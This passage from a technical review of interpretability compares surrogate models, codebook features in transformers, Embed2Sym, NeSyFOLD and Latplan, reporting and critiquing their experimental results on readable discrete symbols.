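A surrogate can give the same label as the classifier for different reasons. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) mentions a stricter check, which compares how important each feature is to the surrogate and to the original model. The knowledge tree has one advantage over a surrogate trained on raw images, because it takes its latent vectors from the classifier's own feature extractor and so cannot use information that the extractor has discarded. It may still weigh the remaining information quite differently from the classifier, and Santhirasekaram and colleagues do not report a comparison of feature importance.

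A surrogate can agree closely with a network and still miss the accuracy that makes the network worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Some matched the network closely but failed to recover its advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Classification with a knowledge tree is a different setting, but a similar problem can arise. If a simple classifier is right 90 per cent of the time and a network 98 per cent, a surrogate can agree with the network on 90 per cent of images without capturing any of the extra 8 points.

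A more complex surrogate can usually imitate a network better, but it is harder to read. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) shows that this trade-off is easier when a surrogate has to cover only a small neighbourhood of inputs. The knowledge tree lacks this advantage because it explains each image with an excerpt from one tree that covers all classes. Santhirasekaram and colleagues suggest developing the method into a stand-alone model, which would not have to match a second network.

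## Codebooks built into the network itself

A network that computes through its own codes doesn't need a surrogate. If a layer can pass on only a few codes from a finite list, the active codes are a complete record of what that layer contributed. This record always matches the model, unlike the knowledge tree, which sometimes differs from its classifier.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built language models on this principle. They point out that no feature in an ordinary network is ever completely off, so a researcher who explains all of a neuron's strong activations may still miss information that passes through weak ones. An unselected code contributes exactly zero, so it can't pass any information along. Discrete codes also make it easy to test an explanation. A researcher can swap one code for another and see whether the output changes as expected, without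 deciding how strongly to activate a feature.

### How a codebook fits into a transformer

Tamkin and colleagues applied the method to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, though it could be applied to any neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and predicts each token from the ones before it. It keeps a vector for every token. In each layer, several attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while an MLP block, a small feedforward network, processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the block add their results to the vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

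A codebook can sit at the output of each attention head, each MLP block or both, just before the result enters the residual stream. The stream has no codebook, because deep networks train better when this path stays intact. If heads and MLP blocks both have codebooks, everything the layers add to the stream comes from a finite list. If only the heads have them, the MLP blocks still add continuous vectors, so the codes fully record the heads' output but not the layer's.

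The model chooses codes by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. For an activation a and a code c, it is

sim(a, c) = a·c / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

The model computes this for every code in the codebook, picks the k most similar codes and replaces a with their sum. Take the vector (0.8, 0.3) and the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) from the earlier example. The similarities are 0.94, 0.35 and −0.94. With k = 1 the model passes on (1, 0), and with k = 2 it passes on (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is farther from the original vector than (1, 0), extra codes only help once training has adapted them to work as sums. The vector's length doesn't affect the choice, so (8, 3) would get the same codes as (0.8, 0.3).

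This is a severe restriction. A vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers takes up 16,384 bits. Choosing one code out of 10,000 takes 14 bits, choosing eight takes 91, and choosing 100 takes 804.

Tamkin and colleagues insert the codebooks into a trained model and then fine-tune it, which means that they continue its training. The loss is

L = L_LM + λ · MSE(C(x), sg[x])

The first term is the usual language-modelling loss, which penalises the model for giving the correct next token a low probability. The second is the mean squared error between a codebook's input x and its output C(x), and λ is 1. This reconstruction loss stops the codes from growing ever longer, which could otherwise happen because cosine similarity ignores length. The stop-gradient operator sg prevents the reconstruction loss from changing x, because letting it do so harmed the network's abilities in early trials. Unlike the VQ-VAE,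 the method has no commitment loss, and the language-modelling loss trains the chosen codes directly. The straight-through estimator passes gradients back through the discrete choice of codes.

The rest of the network has to adapt to the codebooks. When Tamkin and colleagues froze their largest model and trained only its codebooks, it predicted 31 per cent of next tokens correctly, compared with 46 per cent after full fine-tuning. They acknowledge that fine-tuning produces a new network, so its codes don't explain the original one.

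### Codes for the states of a machine

Checking whether codes match the features of real text is hard because nobody has a full list of those features. Tamkin and colleagues therefore began with artificial data from a finite state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Their machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten possible successors, picked at random in advance and all equally likely. The transformer's input is only a string of digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit, the transformer has to detect where each state begins, identify the state and retrieve its successors.

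The analysed model has four layers, with codebooks on both the heads and the MLP blocks and only one active code per codebook. Some codes in the last three MLP blocks respond to the second digit of a particular state, such as the 0 in state 40. Other codes respond to a particular digit after a particular state. The machine allows 686 such combinations, but each MLP layer has only 128 neurons, so an ordinary network could not give every combination its own neuron and would have to store them in superposition.

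Tamkin and colleagues compared codes with neurons by treating each code or neuron as a detector for a state and measuring its precision, the share of its responses that are correct. For each code, they looked for the most precise neuron that detected the same share of the state's occurrences. The codes averaged 97.1 per cent precision and these neurons 70.5 per cent. This is strong evidence that codes are easier to interpret than single neurons, though superposition makes single neurons a weak baseline.

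The swapping experiment tested whether the model uses these codes. After the model reads state 40, for example, its prediction should favour the first digits of 40's successors. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the code for the current state with the code for another state and let the network finish its computation. They measured how far the new prediction was from the model's usual prediction for the other state, averaged over 500 random transitions. Swapping the state codes in the MLP blocks moved the prediction most of the way towards the model's usual prediction for the other state. Swapping the codes for a state plus a digit made the two predictions almost identical.

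Swaps in a single MLP block, or in all the attention heads, had a much smaller effect. The network evidently stores the current state in several MLP blocks at once, so finding the code for state 40 in one block doesn't show that the prediction depends on that block alone.

The meaning of the codes also changes from layer to layer. In the later layers, several states often share a code, and these states tend to have similar predictions for the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network shifts from identifying the state to predicting the next digit. A late code may then represent a group of likely next digits, even if a researcher first noticed it in connection with state 40. The researchers found no pattern in other codes.

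Most codes in this model never became active. Each codebook had 10,000 codes, but the first MLP block used only 11 of them, roughly one for each digit, and the last used 247. This looks like the codebook collapse seen in image models, but here it does little harm to interpretation, because a person has fewer codes to examine. Starting with smaller codebooks made the model less accurate, so the spare codes seem to help during training.

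The analysed model was poor at its task. Only 64 per cent of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97 per cent for the same transformer without codebooks. Versions with more active codes came much closer to the original transformer's rate, but the state codes and the swaps come from the version with fewer active codes, so the experiment doesn't show that a more accurate codebook model would be as easy to interpret.

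### Steering language models by topic

Tamkin and colleagues then moved to natural language, fine-tuning a one-layer model with 21 million parameters (adjustable weights) on simple children's stories and a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The versions they analysed have codebooks only on the attention heads, with eight active codes in each. The MLP blocks still add continuous vectors to the residual stream, so people can no longer inspect everything the model uses.

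Many codes responded to recognisable features of the text, including months after a preposition, names starting with B, square units and negative emotions. They sometimes missed the most relevant word. A code for fighting might respond to "the" but not to "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information at one token and retrieves it from another. Codes matched simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with an average precision more than 30 per cent higher than that of the best neurons. Tamkin and colleagues concede that this test may favour the codes slightly, because they first picked codes that looked interpretable and then wrote the patterns to match.

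They also used codes to change what the models wrote about. They collected codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, since these might represent its topic. They read examples and kept the codes that seemed to fit a topic such as football. While the model generated text, they switched these codes on at every token. In one version, the topic code replaced the least similar of a head's eight active codes, and in the other, eight copies of it replaced all eight. The table gives the percentage of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic.

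| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced | Words that count as a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95 | football, soccer, goal, stadium, fifa, player, trophy, league |
| Video game | 2.5 | 55 | 75 | game |
| Film | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90 | movie, tv, television, film, media |
| Song | 20 | 32.5 | 85 | song, music, mtv |

The children's-story model gave similar results. Replacing one code per head raised mentions of fire from 2.5 to 100 per cent and of dragons from 2.5 to 65 per cent. The conference version of the paper, *Codebook Features* (2024), reports that codes can also steer the gender of pronouns.

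These increases are too large to be accidental, so the codes do influence what the model writes. They are weaker evidence that each code represents its topic, because researchers chose the codes by hand and a text counted as mentioning a topic if it contained a word from a list. The word "game" in an article about chess would count as a mention of video games, and "player" or "league" in an article about baseball would count as a mention of football. The samples also appear to be small, since every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit 40 texts per condition.

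Replacing all eight codes also removes everything else that the head would have passed on. The list of words doesn't measure whether the text still makes sense. In one steered example, a passage that begins with a war turns into an account of an American football conference in 1946. Tamkin and colleagues describe many of the steered children's stories as incoherent, although the topics mostly appear in grammatical sentences.

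The number of codes is a further problem. The Wikipedia model has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, for a total of 384 codebooks. At the default size of 10,000 codes each, they contain 3.84 million codes, 3,072 of which are active at every token. Researchers can search for codes related to football, but they can't read through all the codes. Tamkin and colleagues found that most codes in their single-layer models were interpretable, but many in the larger models were not.

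### Two designs with a looser bottleneck

The main argument for codebook features depends on a hard bottleneck, where no information can bypass the codes. Some later models said to have similar benefits lack this bottleneck.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, learn codes from a language model's activations without changing the model. They analyse two layers together because the residual stream carries features forward, and analysing each layer separately would find many of them twice. An encoder slightly adjusts each vector from the lower layer, and a quantiser replaces it with one of 400 codes. A decoder then predicts the higher layer's vectors. During training, the quantiser chooses randomly among the five nearest codes, favouring closer ones, which spreads use more evenly across the codebook.

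The language model never computes with these codes, so the method is more like a surrogate than like codebook features. The decoder also receives the unquantised vectors from the lower layer, so it may predict the higher layer well even if the codes leave out something important. But the method can be applied to larger models, including LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters, without any loss of performance.

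To test their codes, Garg and colleagues found the word in each sentence that contributed most to the language model's prediction and looked up its code. They removed that code's direction from the vector that represents the whole sentence, then checked whether a small classifier could still assign the right label. The effect was largest for the model RoBERTa on film reviews, where accuracy fell from 88 to 6 per cent, the relative drop of 93 per cent highlighted in the abstract. Removing the direction of some other active code left accuracy at 62 per cent, so the drop depended on which code they removed.

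Film reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier with no information would get about half of them right. A score of 6 per cent means that the removal caused most sentences to be classified wrongly, which is different from erasing a concept. A version of the method that used only one layer did almost as well, with a drop of 92.8 per cent, so the link between layers added very little in this case.

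Results elsewhere were mixed. The cross-layer method caused the largest drop in five of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and ordinary clustering did so in three. With LLaMA-2, the cross-layer method caused drops of between 1.6 and 13.3 per cent, and clustering caused larger drops on all three datasets.

Garg and colleagues also showed 14 people word clouds made from the codes for 19 film-review sentences. Without seeing the sentences, the participants guessed the model's prediction correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for word clouds from clustering. This is encouraging because participants had to predict the model's output, including its mistakes, from the codes. However, the study used few sentences from a single dataset and left out the single-layer version and sparse autoencoders. A panel of four language models rated all the methods on a scale from 1 to 3,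 where 2 means "fair". The cross-layer codes averaged 1.89, and the other methods averaged between 1.68 and 1.82. The codes probably capture directions that matter for sentiment in smaller models, but the evidence for LLaMA-2 is weak.

Liu (2025), in *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue*, puts codes back inside the network and makes a more ambitious claim, that the model reasons in a symbolic language of its own. The model is a two-layer transformer that sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Each layer chooses from 256 codes and adds the result to its input:

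x + g · W(z)

Here x is the continuous input, z is the chosen code, W is a learned transformation and g is a gate between 0 and 1. Because x goes through unchanged, the network can classify a text without using the code. Extra loss terms reward codes that occur mainly with one class and gates that open when the prediction is correct. The explanation of a prediction consists of the gate values and the codes chosen in the two layers.

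The reported accuracy was 50.9 per cent after the first phase of training and 47.3 per cent after the second. Guessing among four equally common classes would give 25 per cent. Liu describes the accuracy as comparable to a baseline model's but gives no figure for the baseline. The passage on how closely codes match classes contains placeholders instead of numbers.

The published examples undermine the claim further, because they use the same pair, code 227 followed by code 227, to explain why the model assigned a basketball headline to sports and a headline about the war in Iraq to world news. In the model's records, 35 per cent of the uses of code 227 fall under sports, 30 per cent under business and 24 per cent under science and technology, which leaves about 11 per cent for world news. Predictions with this pair were right 49.3 per cent of the time, close to the model's overall accuracy,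 so the pair is little help in predicting either the class or the chance of an error. Of the 598 recorded uses of the code, 596 belong to this pair, so counting only the pair would barely change the class percentages, despite Liu's argument that the whole pair matters more than its parts.

For the Iraq headline, the software reports the codes of the most similar item in its records, one about an Iraqi election, instead of running the model on the headline itself. Others could test the study's design, but the results do not support the claim of symbolic reasoning.

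### Speed and compatibility

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Ablating Transformers* that codebook features alter the standard transformer so much that it runs more slowly and is harder to use with existing software. They also criticise the evidence for interpretability as mostly qualitative. That criticism is fair for much of the work on natural language, but less so for the state machine experiments, which measured both precision and the effect of swaps.

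Codebooks slow a model down because it has to compare each head's output with thousands of codes. To reduce the slowdown, Tamkin and colleagues use FAISS, a software library that finds the most similar vectors faster than a full comparison does. In their measurements, codebooks cut the speed of a model with 70 million parameters from 57.5 to 27.9 tokens per second, and FAISS raised it to 37.4. The model with 410 million parameters slowed from 14.8 to 4.6 tokens per second, and FAISS raised its speed to 7.2.

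Fast search recovers part of the loss, but the larger model still runs at about half its original speed. The remaining slowdown was also greater for the larger model than for the smaller one, which suggests that much bigger models could slow down even more. Tamkin and colleagues expect further improvements and consider some delay acceptable in exchange for interpretability. That delay may be acceptable for an occasional safety check, but halving the speed would roughly double the computing cost of a service that answers millions of requests. Even with fast search, the software still has to support the codebooks.

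Ferrao and colleagues propose a method that makes discrete choices only during training. Learned gates keep a small number of neurons and attention units active in each layer and switch off the rest. The model makes one prediction with the gates and one without, and learns from the sum of both errors. After training, it runs without the gates as a standard transformer, at normal speed.

They tested this on children's stories with a model of about three million parameters. One measure was the size of the circuit, which is the set of connections the model needs to identify the indirect object of a sentence. The ordinary model's circuit had 79 connections, and the smallest circuit among the models trained with gates had 30. The models with gates had higher perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13 to 22 per cent.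 The circuit sizes followed no clear pattern. In one variant, they were 36, 30, 54 and 36 as the number of active units fell from eight to one, so some of the improvement may depend on the particular training run.

More importantly, the finished model has no codes. Once the gates are gone, its activations are continuous and any neuron can carry a little information. The method may make a network tidier without slowing it down, but the result lacks the complete record that built-in codebooks are meant to provide.

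### Readable parts without explicit rules

Codebook features show which codes are active, but not the rules by which some codes lead to others. Between codebooks, the network still computes with ordinary attention heads and MLP blocks, whose weights are no easier to read than before. The state-machine model can recognise state 40 and predict a likely successor, such as 46 or 59, but it contains no rule listing that state's ten successors for a person to read or correct.

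Researchers might try to recover such rules by recording which codes follow which. In the state-machine model, the four heads of the first layer use 40, 45, 41 and 49 codes, and the MLP block uses 11. Together they allow almost 40 million combinations, although most probably never occur. In the Wikipedia model, a single head can select eight of 10,000 codes in about 2⁹¹ ways. A complete table is impossible, so any readable rules would have to cover many combinations at once.

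Tamkin and colleagues hope that discrete codes will make it easier to trace circuits from layer to layer, but they leave this to future work. Their codes are therefore not yet symbols in the sense used for the knowledge tree, where explicit links join each code to a more abstract one. Swapping codes can show what a code does in a given context, but to write a rule, we would also need to know in which other contexts it does the same.

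## Stand-alone models that classify or plan with learned symbols

When rules over symbols decide a model's output, people can change the rules without retraining the part that recognises the symbols. A symbolic reasoner also applies its rules exactly, no matter how many steps a problem takes, while a neural network may make more errors as the number of steps grows. The knowledge tree has neither advantage as long as it imitates a classifier, and codebook features lack explicit rules.

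Santhirasekaram and colleagues proposed developing the knowledge tree into a stand-alone model that generalises better. Such a tree would have to learn from true labels instead of the classifier's predictions. The feature extractor would probably need further training too, since its vectors suit the layers the tree replaces and may not lie close to a small number of codes.

A stand-alone tree would also have no original network to fall back on, so its errors would be wrong predictions and not just missing explanations. The rules would need to change too, because the tree's chains can assign one image to two classes, and a linear layer then picks one. A stand-alone tree that kept this layer would still make its final decision with numerical weights. There appears to be no published version of the tree with these changes, but other groups have built stand-alone models in different ways.

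### Embed2Sym: naming clusters with known rules

*Embed2Sym* (Aspis, Broda and colleagues, 2022) starts with tasks where people know the rule but have no labels for the symbols. Its main example is adding handwritten digits. Each training example contains two images and the sum of the two digits, such as 7, but no labels for the individual digits.

Earlier systems, such as DeepProbLog and NeurASP, connect a neural network directly to a logical reasoner and train the network through it. The reasoner works backwards from the sum to the digits that could have produced it. Training soon becomes too slow as the numbers get longer, because there are more pairs to consider. A sum of 7 allows eight pairs of single digits, from 0 + 7 to 7 + 0. With two-digit numbers, a sum of 99 allows 100 pairs, and with 15-digit numbers there can be as many as 10¹⁵.

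Embed2Sym applies logic only after training. An encoder turns each of two digit images into a latent vector, and a second network predicts the sum of the digits from the two vectors. Both networks learn from the sums, without labels for the individual digits. The second network predicts accurately only if the encoder gives similar vectors to images of the same digit, so ten clusters form in the latent space. The k-means algorithm then finds these clusters, which serve as ten symbols not yet matched to digits.

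To match clusters to digits, Embed2Sym uses Clingo, a solver for answer set programming, a language for stating logical rules and constraints. The solver looks for the one-to-one assignment of digits to clusters that makes the most sums correct. It does not require every sum to be correct, because some images land in the wrong cluster. There are 3,628,800 possible assignments, but a few examples rule out most of them. If two images from cluster A have the sum 8, A should be 4. If an image from A and an image from B have the sum 7, B should be 3. Clustering and labelling together used only 100 examples. Finally, the rule of addition replaces the second network.

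Aspis and colleagues also tested longer numbers, with 30,000 training examples for each length. They stopped any system that took more than four hours to train. The table gives the percentage of test sums that each system got completely right.

| Digits in each number | Neural network alone | Embed2Sym | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | Embed2Sym's training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 41 s |
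| 2 | 82.1 | 94.3 | over 4 hours | 95.0 | 69 s |
| 3 | 22.5 | 93.9 | over 4 hours | over 4 hours | 100 s |
| 4 | 0.7 | 91.6 | over 4 hours | over 4 hours | 123 s |
| 15 | 0.0 | 66.4 | over 4 hours | over 4 hours | 434 s |

The neural network alone could not add long numbers, but its encoder still learned to tell the digits apart. For 15-digit numbers, Embed2Sym identified 98.64 per cent of digits correctly. An addition problem of this length contains 30 digits, so the chance of reading them all correctly is about 0.9864³⁰, or 66.3 per cent. This is almost exactly the share of sums Embed2Sym got right, so nearly all of its errors came from misread digits rather than the reasoning.

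This result shows how much a correct rule helps, but the comparison with the neural network is uneven. The designers gave Embed2Sym the rule of addition, while the network had to infer it from examples. Aspis and colleagues also used a simple network for the reasoning part and acknowledge that harder reasoning could require a more sophisticated one. The comparison with DeepProbLog and NeurASP is fairer because those systems also had the rule. Embed2Sym's main advantage over them was speed.

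Embed2Sym kept this advantage in a test with harder images, where photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles stood for the ten digits. It got 84.5 per cent of the sums right after about 98 minutes of training, and the neural network alone got 84.7 per cent. DeepProbLog had reached 55.3 per cent by the four-hour limit, though it might have improved with more time.

In a different task, deciding whether a given digit appears in a set of images, the symbols made the model less accurate. With 20 images in the set, the neural network alone was right 99.5 per cent of the time and Embed2Sym 93.5 per cent. With three to five images, the symbols reduced accuracy by between one and two percentage points. Aspis and colleagues explain that the network can answer "yes" when several images might be a 4, without determining which of them is. Embed2Sym discards this uncertainty because it has to assign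 one digit to every image before it can apply its rule.

In return, people can change the task without further training. If they replace the addition rule with a multiplication rule, the same encoder and clusters supply the digits. Since Embed2Sym identified about 98.9 per cent of digits correctly in the single-digit task, it should multiply about as reliably as it adds. The neural network by itself would have to learn multiplication from new examples.

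Embed2Sym needs a list of each symbol's possible values in advance, and its rule has to distinguish those values. If the task were only to decide whether two digits match, every assignment of digits to clusters would fit equally well, and the solver might label the 3s as 7s. This would be a simple case of a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gets right answers using symbols with the wrong meanings. Aspis and colleagues stress that Embed2Sym doesn't explain why the encoder puts an image into a particular cluster. The encoder might rely on an accidental feature of the training images, and the rules would not reveal it.

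### NeSyFOLD: learning rules from binary features

Few people could write down a rule that separates photographs of bedrooms from photographs of bathrooms, though they know the rule for adding digits. NeSyFOLD, a framework by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, learns such classification rules from a trained convolutional network. Such a network scans an image with many small filters, each responding to a local pattern. Filters in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in late layers may respond to whole objects.

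NeSyFOLD turns the response of each filter in a neural network's late layers into a 1 or a 0, so each image becomes a row of bits. A rule-learning algorithm then looks for combinations of bits that go with each class and expresses them as an answer set program with defaults and exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the example of a rule that classifies an image as a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. The rules replace the network's final layers, and an interpreter can print the exact reasons for each decision.

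The condition about the sink is an improvement on the knowledge tree, whose symbol chains can't refer to absent symbols.

At first, the conditions refer to numbered filters. An automatic labelling algorithm then replaces the numbers with words such as "bed". But the rules still operate on the filters, so if the filter labelled "bed" also responds to sofas, the printed explanation will describe the computation correctly but may be wrong about what is in the picture.

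Converting responses to bits also loses information. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, responses of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1, although they may reflect very different amounts of evidence, while 0.49 and 0.51 become different bits. To reduce this problem, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a sparsity loss during training. This loss drives different filters to be active for different classes and pushes their outputs towards 0 or 1, so that rounding changes them little.

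The reported accuracy is 9 per cent higher than that of previous methods, and the rule sets are 53 per cent smaller on average. The gap in accuracy between the rules and an ordinary convolutional network narrowed to 3 per cent. People find a rule set much harder to understand as the number of conditions grows. The reduction is substantial, but the rules may still be hard to read, since a set of 200 conditions would still have 94 after shrinking by that much. The sparsity loss also changes the network, which is acceptable for a stand-alone model but would defeat the purpose of a surrogate.

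Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, are harder to convert into rules because they have no filters that each detect a local pattern, and their attention mechanism mixes information from all over the image. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adds a layer to serve the same purpose as the filters. This layer combines the patches according to the attention they receive and learns neurons that are each meant to respond to one high-level concept, such as an object. The design borrows from sparse autoencoders, which keep a continuous strength for each feature, but makes every neuron either on or off so that rules can use it.

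*Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) trains a network and its rules together, unlike NeSyFOLD, which learns its rules after the network has formed its features. One test uses a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits that stand for X, O or a blank cell. The network has three output units for each cell, with no meanings assigned in advance. After training, a person names each unit after the kind of cell it responds to and uses these names to read the learned formulas. Across 30 training runs on this small problem, the method scored about as well as a purely neural baseline, except in two runs where the baseline got stuck predicting only the most common class.

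### Latplan: planning from unlabelled images

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. It needs a symbolic description of the problem, in which a state is a list of propositions that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the action to be possible, and effects, which are the propositions it makes true or false. People usually write these descriptions by hand. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) presented Latplan, a system that learns its propositions from images.

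Latplan trains on pairs of images that show a scene before and after an action, such as sliding a tile in a puzzle. The pairs come without action names or scene descriptions. An autoencoder learns to represent each image with a fixed number of binary variables and to rebuild the image from them. It uses the binary form of Gumbel-softmax during training, and each variable then serves as a proposition.

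The simplest way to obtain actions is to copy them from the data. If one image has the bits 0011 and the next has 0101, the action requires the first two propositions to be false and the last two to be true, and it makes the second true and the third false. This method can only reproduce moves that appear in the training data, and for most problems nobody can collect every possible move.

The journal version of *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that learns more general actions. One part assigns each pair of states one of up to 6,000 action labels. Another part predicts the second state from the first state and the label. An unrestricted network could make an action's effects depend on the current state in complicated ways, which would produce a description too large for ordinary planners. Latplan therefore learns one number for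 each combination of action and proposition, and adds it to the proposition's current value. A large positive number makes the proposition true, a large negative one makes it false, and a number near zero leaves it unchanged.

The network learns preconditions by the same method in reverse, predicting the earlier state from the later one. Latplan then writes its propositions and actions to a file in the standard planning language. A user poses a problem by supplying images of the starting state and the goal. Latplan encodes both images, an existing planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan, and the autoencoder's decoder turns each state in the plan into an image.

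Latplan's training data covered only a small part of most puzzles. The 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles on a three-by-three board, has 967,680 possible moves, and the dataset contained 5,000 of them. LightsOut, in which pressing one light on a five-by-five board also switches its neighbours, has about 839 million possible moves, and its dataset also contained 5,000. Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes through a maze, was better covered, with 20,000 moves in the dataset for a level that has only 23,363 reachable states.

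The table shows results for 40 problems in each domain using merge-and-shrink, one of the planner's search methods. A plan is valid if a checking program found only legal moves in its pictures, and optimal if it is also as short as possible.

| Domain | Plans found | Valid | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, standard goal | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| 15-puzzle made from a photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
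| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut with a distorted image | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stacking blocks | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |

Latplan found valid plans for 256 of the 280 problems, or 91 per cent. This is impressive for a system that starts without labels or rules, but the figure is somewhat optimistic because Asai and colleagues trained 30 configurations for each domain and report the one that solved the most test problems. Most of the problems were no more than 14 moves from the goal, although some 8-puzzle positions need 31.

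Learning preconditions in reverse made a large difference in the harder domains. An earlier version with improvised preconditions found only one valid plan for stacking blocks and 14 for Sokoban. But it did better on the 15-puzzle, finding 40 valid plans, compared with 32 for the version that learned preconditions in reverse.

The 14 invalid plans show that a planner's guarantees apply only to the description it receives. Every plan Fast Downward finds is valid according to that description, but if the network has learned a wrong effect, the plan may include an impossible move. Similarly, merge-and-shrink finds the shortest plan in the learned description of the 8-puzzle, but only six of the 39 valid plans for the standard goal were the shortest for the actual puzzle.

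### Unstable symbols

The values of Latplan's propositions can also change while the scene stays the same. Two photographs of the same puzzle board might get the codes 0110 and 0111. If the decoder ignores the last bit, both codes produce the same picture, so a test of reconstruction quality would not reveal the problem. But a planner treats the codes as different states, so it may search the same position twice, or fail because the learned actions lead to 0110 and the goal is 0111.

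Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, named this the symbol stability problem. They identified two causes. The encoder samples its bits at random, so the same image can get different codes. Small changes in the image, such as from a shaking camera, can also flip any bit whose probability of being true is close to one half.

The usual training method makes the problem worse because it includes a penalty that pulls the probability of each bit towards one half, where the bit is most random. Asai and Kajino discovered that the original Latplan program had the wrong sign on this penalty, so it pushed the probabilities away from one half. They concluded that this error had been essential to the system's early success.

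One remedy is to stop sampling after training. The encoder then sets each bit to its more likely value, so the same image always gets the same code. To deal with noisy images, Asai and Kajino also added a penalty for every bit that is true. An unneeded bit then settles at false, while a bit that helps to rebuild the image can still become true. The journal version achieves this by assuming in advance that a bit is true with a small probability ε. If the encoder gives the bit a probability q, the penalty is

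q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

With the usual ε of 0.5, an undecided bit (q = 0.5) has no penalty, while a bit that is probably false (q = 0.1) has a penalty of 0.37. With ε = 0.1, the undecided bit has a penalty of 0.51 and the probably false one has none. A bit that is almost certainly true (q = 0.99) has a penalty of about 2.2, so it has to improve the picture enough to offset the penalty.

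In the 2019 experiments, the penalty for true bits made the codes far more stable. Asai and Kajino encoded noisy images of the 8-puzzle with 100 bits and measured how much each bit varied. The average variance was 0.084 with the standard training method, 0.0086 with the accidental sign error and 0.0000037 with the new penalty. For a LightsOut board with 16 lights, the codes trained with the new penalty used 16 of the 100 bits, the smallest number that can represent every position.

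Planning also improved, but by less. In one test, Asai and Kajino gave the planner every possible move, so that any failure had to come from the encoding. Without noise, it solved all 100 problems with or without the new penalty. With strong Gaussian noise and 100 bits, it solved six problems without the penalty and 33 with it. The variance results support Asai and Kajino's view that the strength of the penalty is easy to choose, but the planning results support it less. With a weaker penalty, the planner solved only two of the 100 problems, although the bits were still much more stable than with no penalty.

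In the final version of Latplan, stability mattered less. With merge-and-shrink and noisy images, the planner found 238 valid plans when ε was 0.1 and 236 when it was 0.5. With clean images, it found 256 and 248, respectively. Both settings used the encoder without random sampling, and Asai and colleagues again selected the best configuration for each domain, which may have hidden some of the benefit. The lower ε did reduce the number of problems the planner wrongly proved unsolvable.

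Symbols can be stable without being readable. The learned description of the 8-puzzle uses 1,665 actions and 225 propositions that change from state to state. On average, an action makes about six propositions true and 53 false. A proposition need not correspond to anything a person would mention, such as the position of a tile. A follow-up study, *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023), also treats the plan as impossible to interpret directly and relies on the decoded pictures. People can therefore check the steps in Latplan's plan, but can't easily check how it reached them.

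The planner can still exploit the description, so symbols evidently don't need names to support efficient reasoning. Although merge-and-shrink was developed for descriptions written by people, it cut the search time by about a factor of ten compared with a blind search.

Latplan works only in worlds where every action has a predictable result and the image shows everything that matters. Its training also requires sampling states evenly, which is difficult in many real settings. Because its propositions describe whole scenes rather than individual objects, Latplan needs retraining whenever someone adds a new object.

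### What people have to supply

The models differ in how much human knowledge they need, which affects what their symbols mean. Embed2Sym needs the rule of the task, the possible values of each symbol and the final answers, but no labels for the symbols. The rule determines what each cluster means. In an addition task, for example, a cluster stands for 4 because that value makes the sums match the given answers.

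NeSyFOLD doesn't need the rule, but it needs a network trained on labelled images, and its symbols are named only after the filters have formed. In *Logic of Hypotheses*, a person has to inspect the units to name them. Naming them is easy with three kinds of cell but would be a lot of work with hundreds of features, some of which may not match any single word.

People can also define the symbols from the start. In *Greybox XAI* (2022), one network learns to predict annotated attributes from an image, and a separate, transparent classifier learns to predict the class from those attributes. The symbols have agreed meanings, but someone has to annotate the attributes, and the model can't use any feature they leave out.

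Latplan needs no rules or labels, but its data must come in pairs that show the results of single actions, and its design assumes that the world follows the logic of classical planning. Of all these models, it needs the least human description and has the least readable symbols, probably because a known rule or a set of labels ties a model's symbols to human concepts. Training a network only to reconstruct and predict images does not push it to divide the world as people do.

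### Readable checkpoints inside a language model

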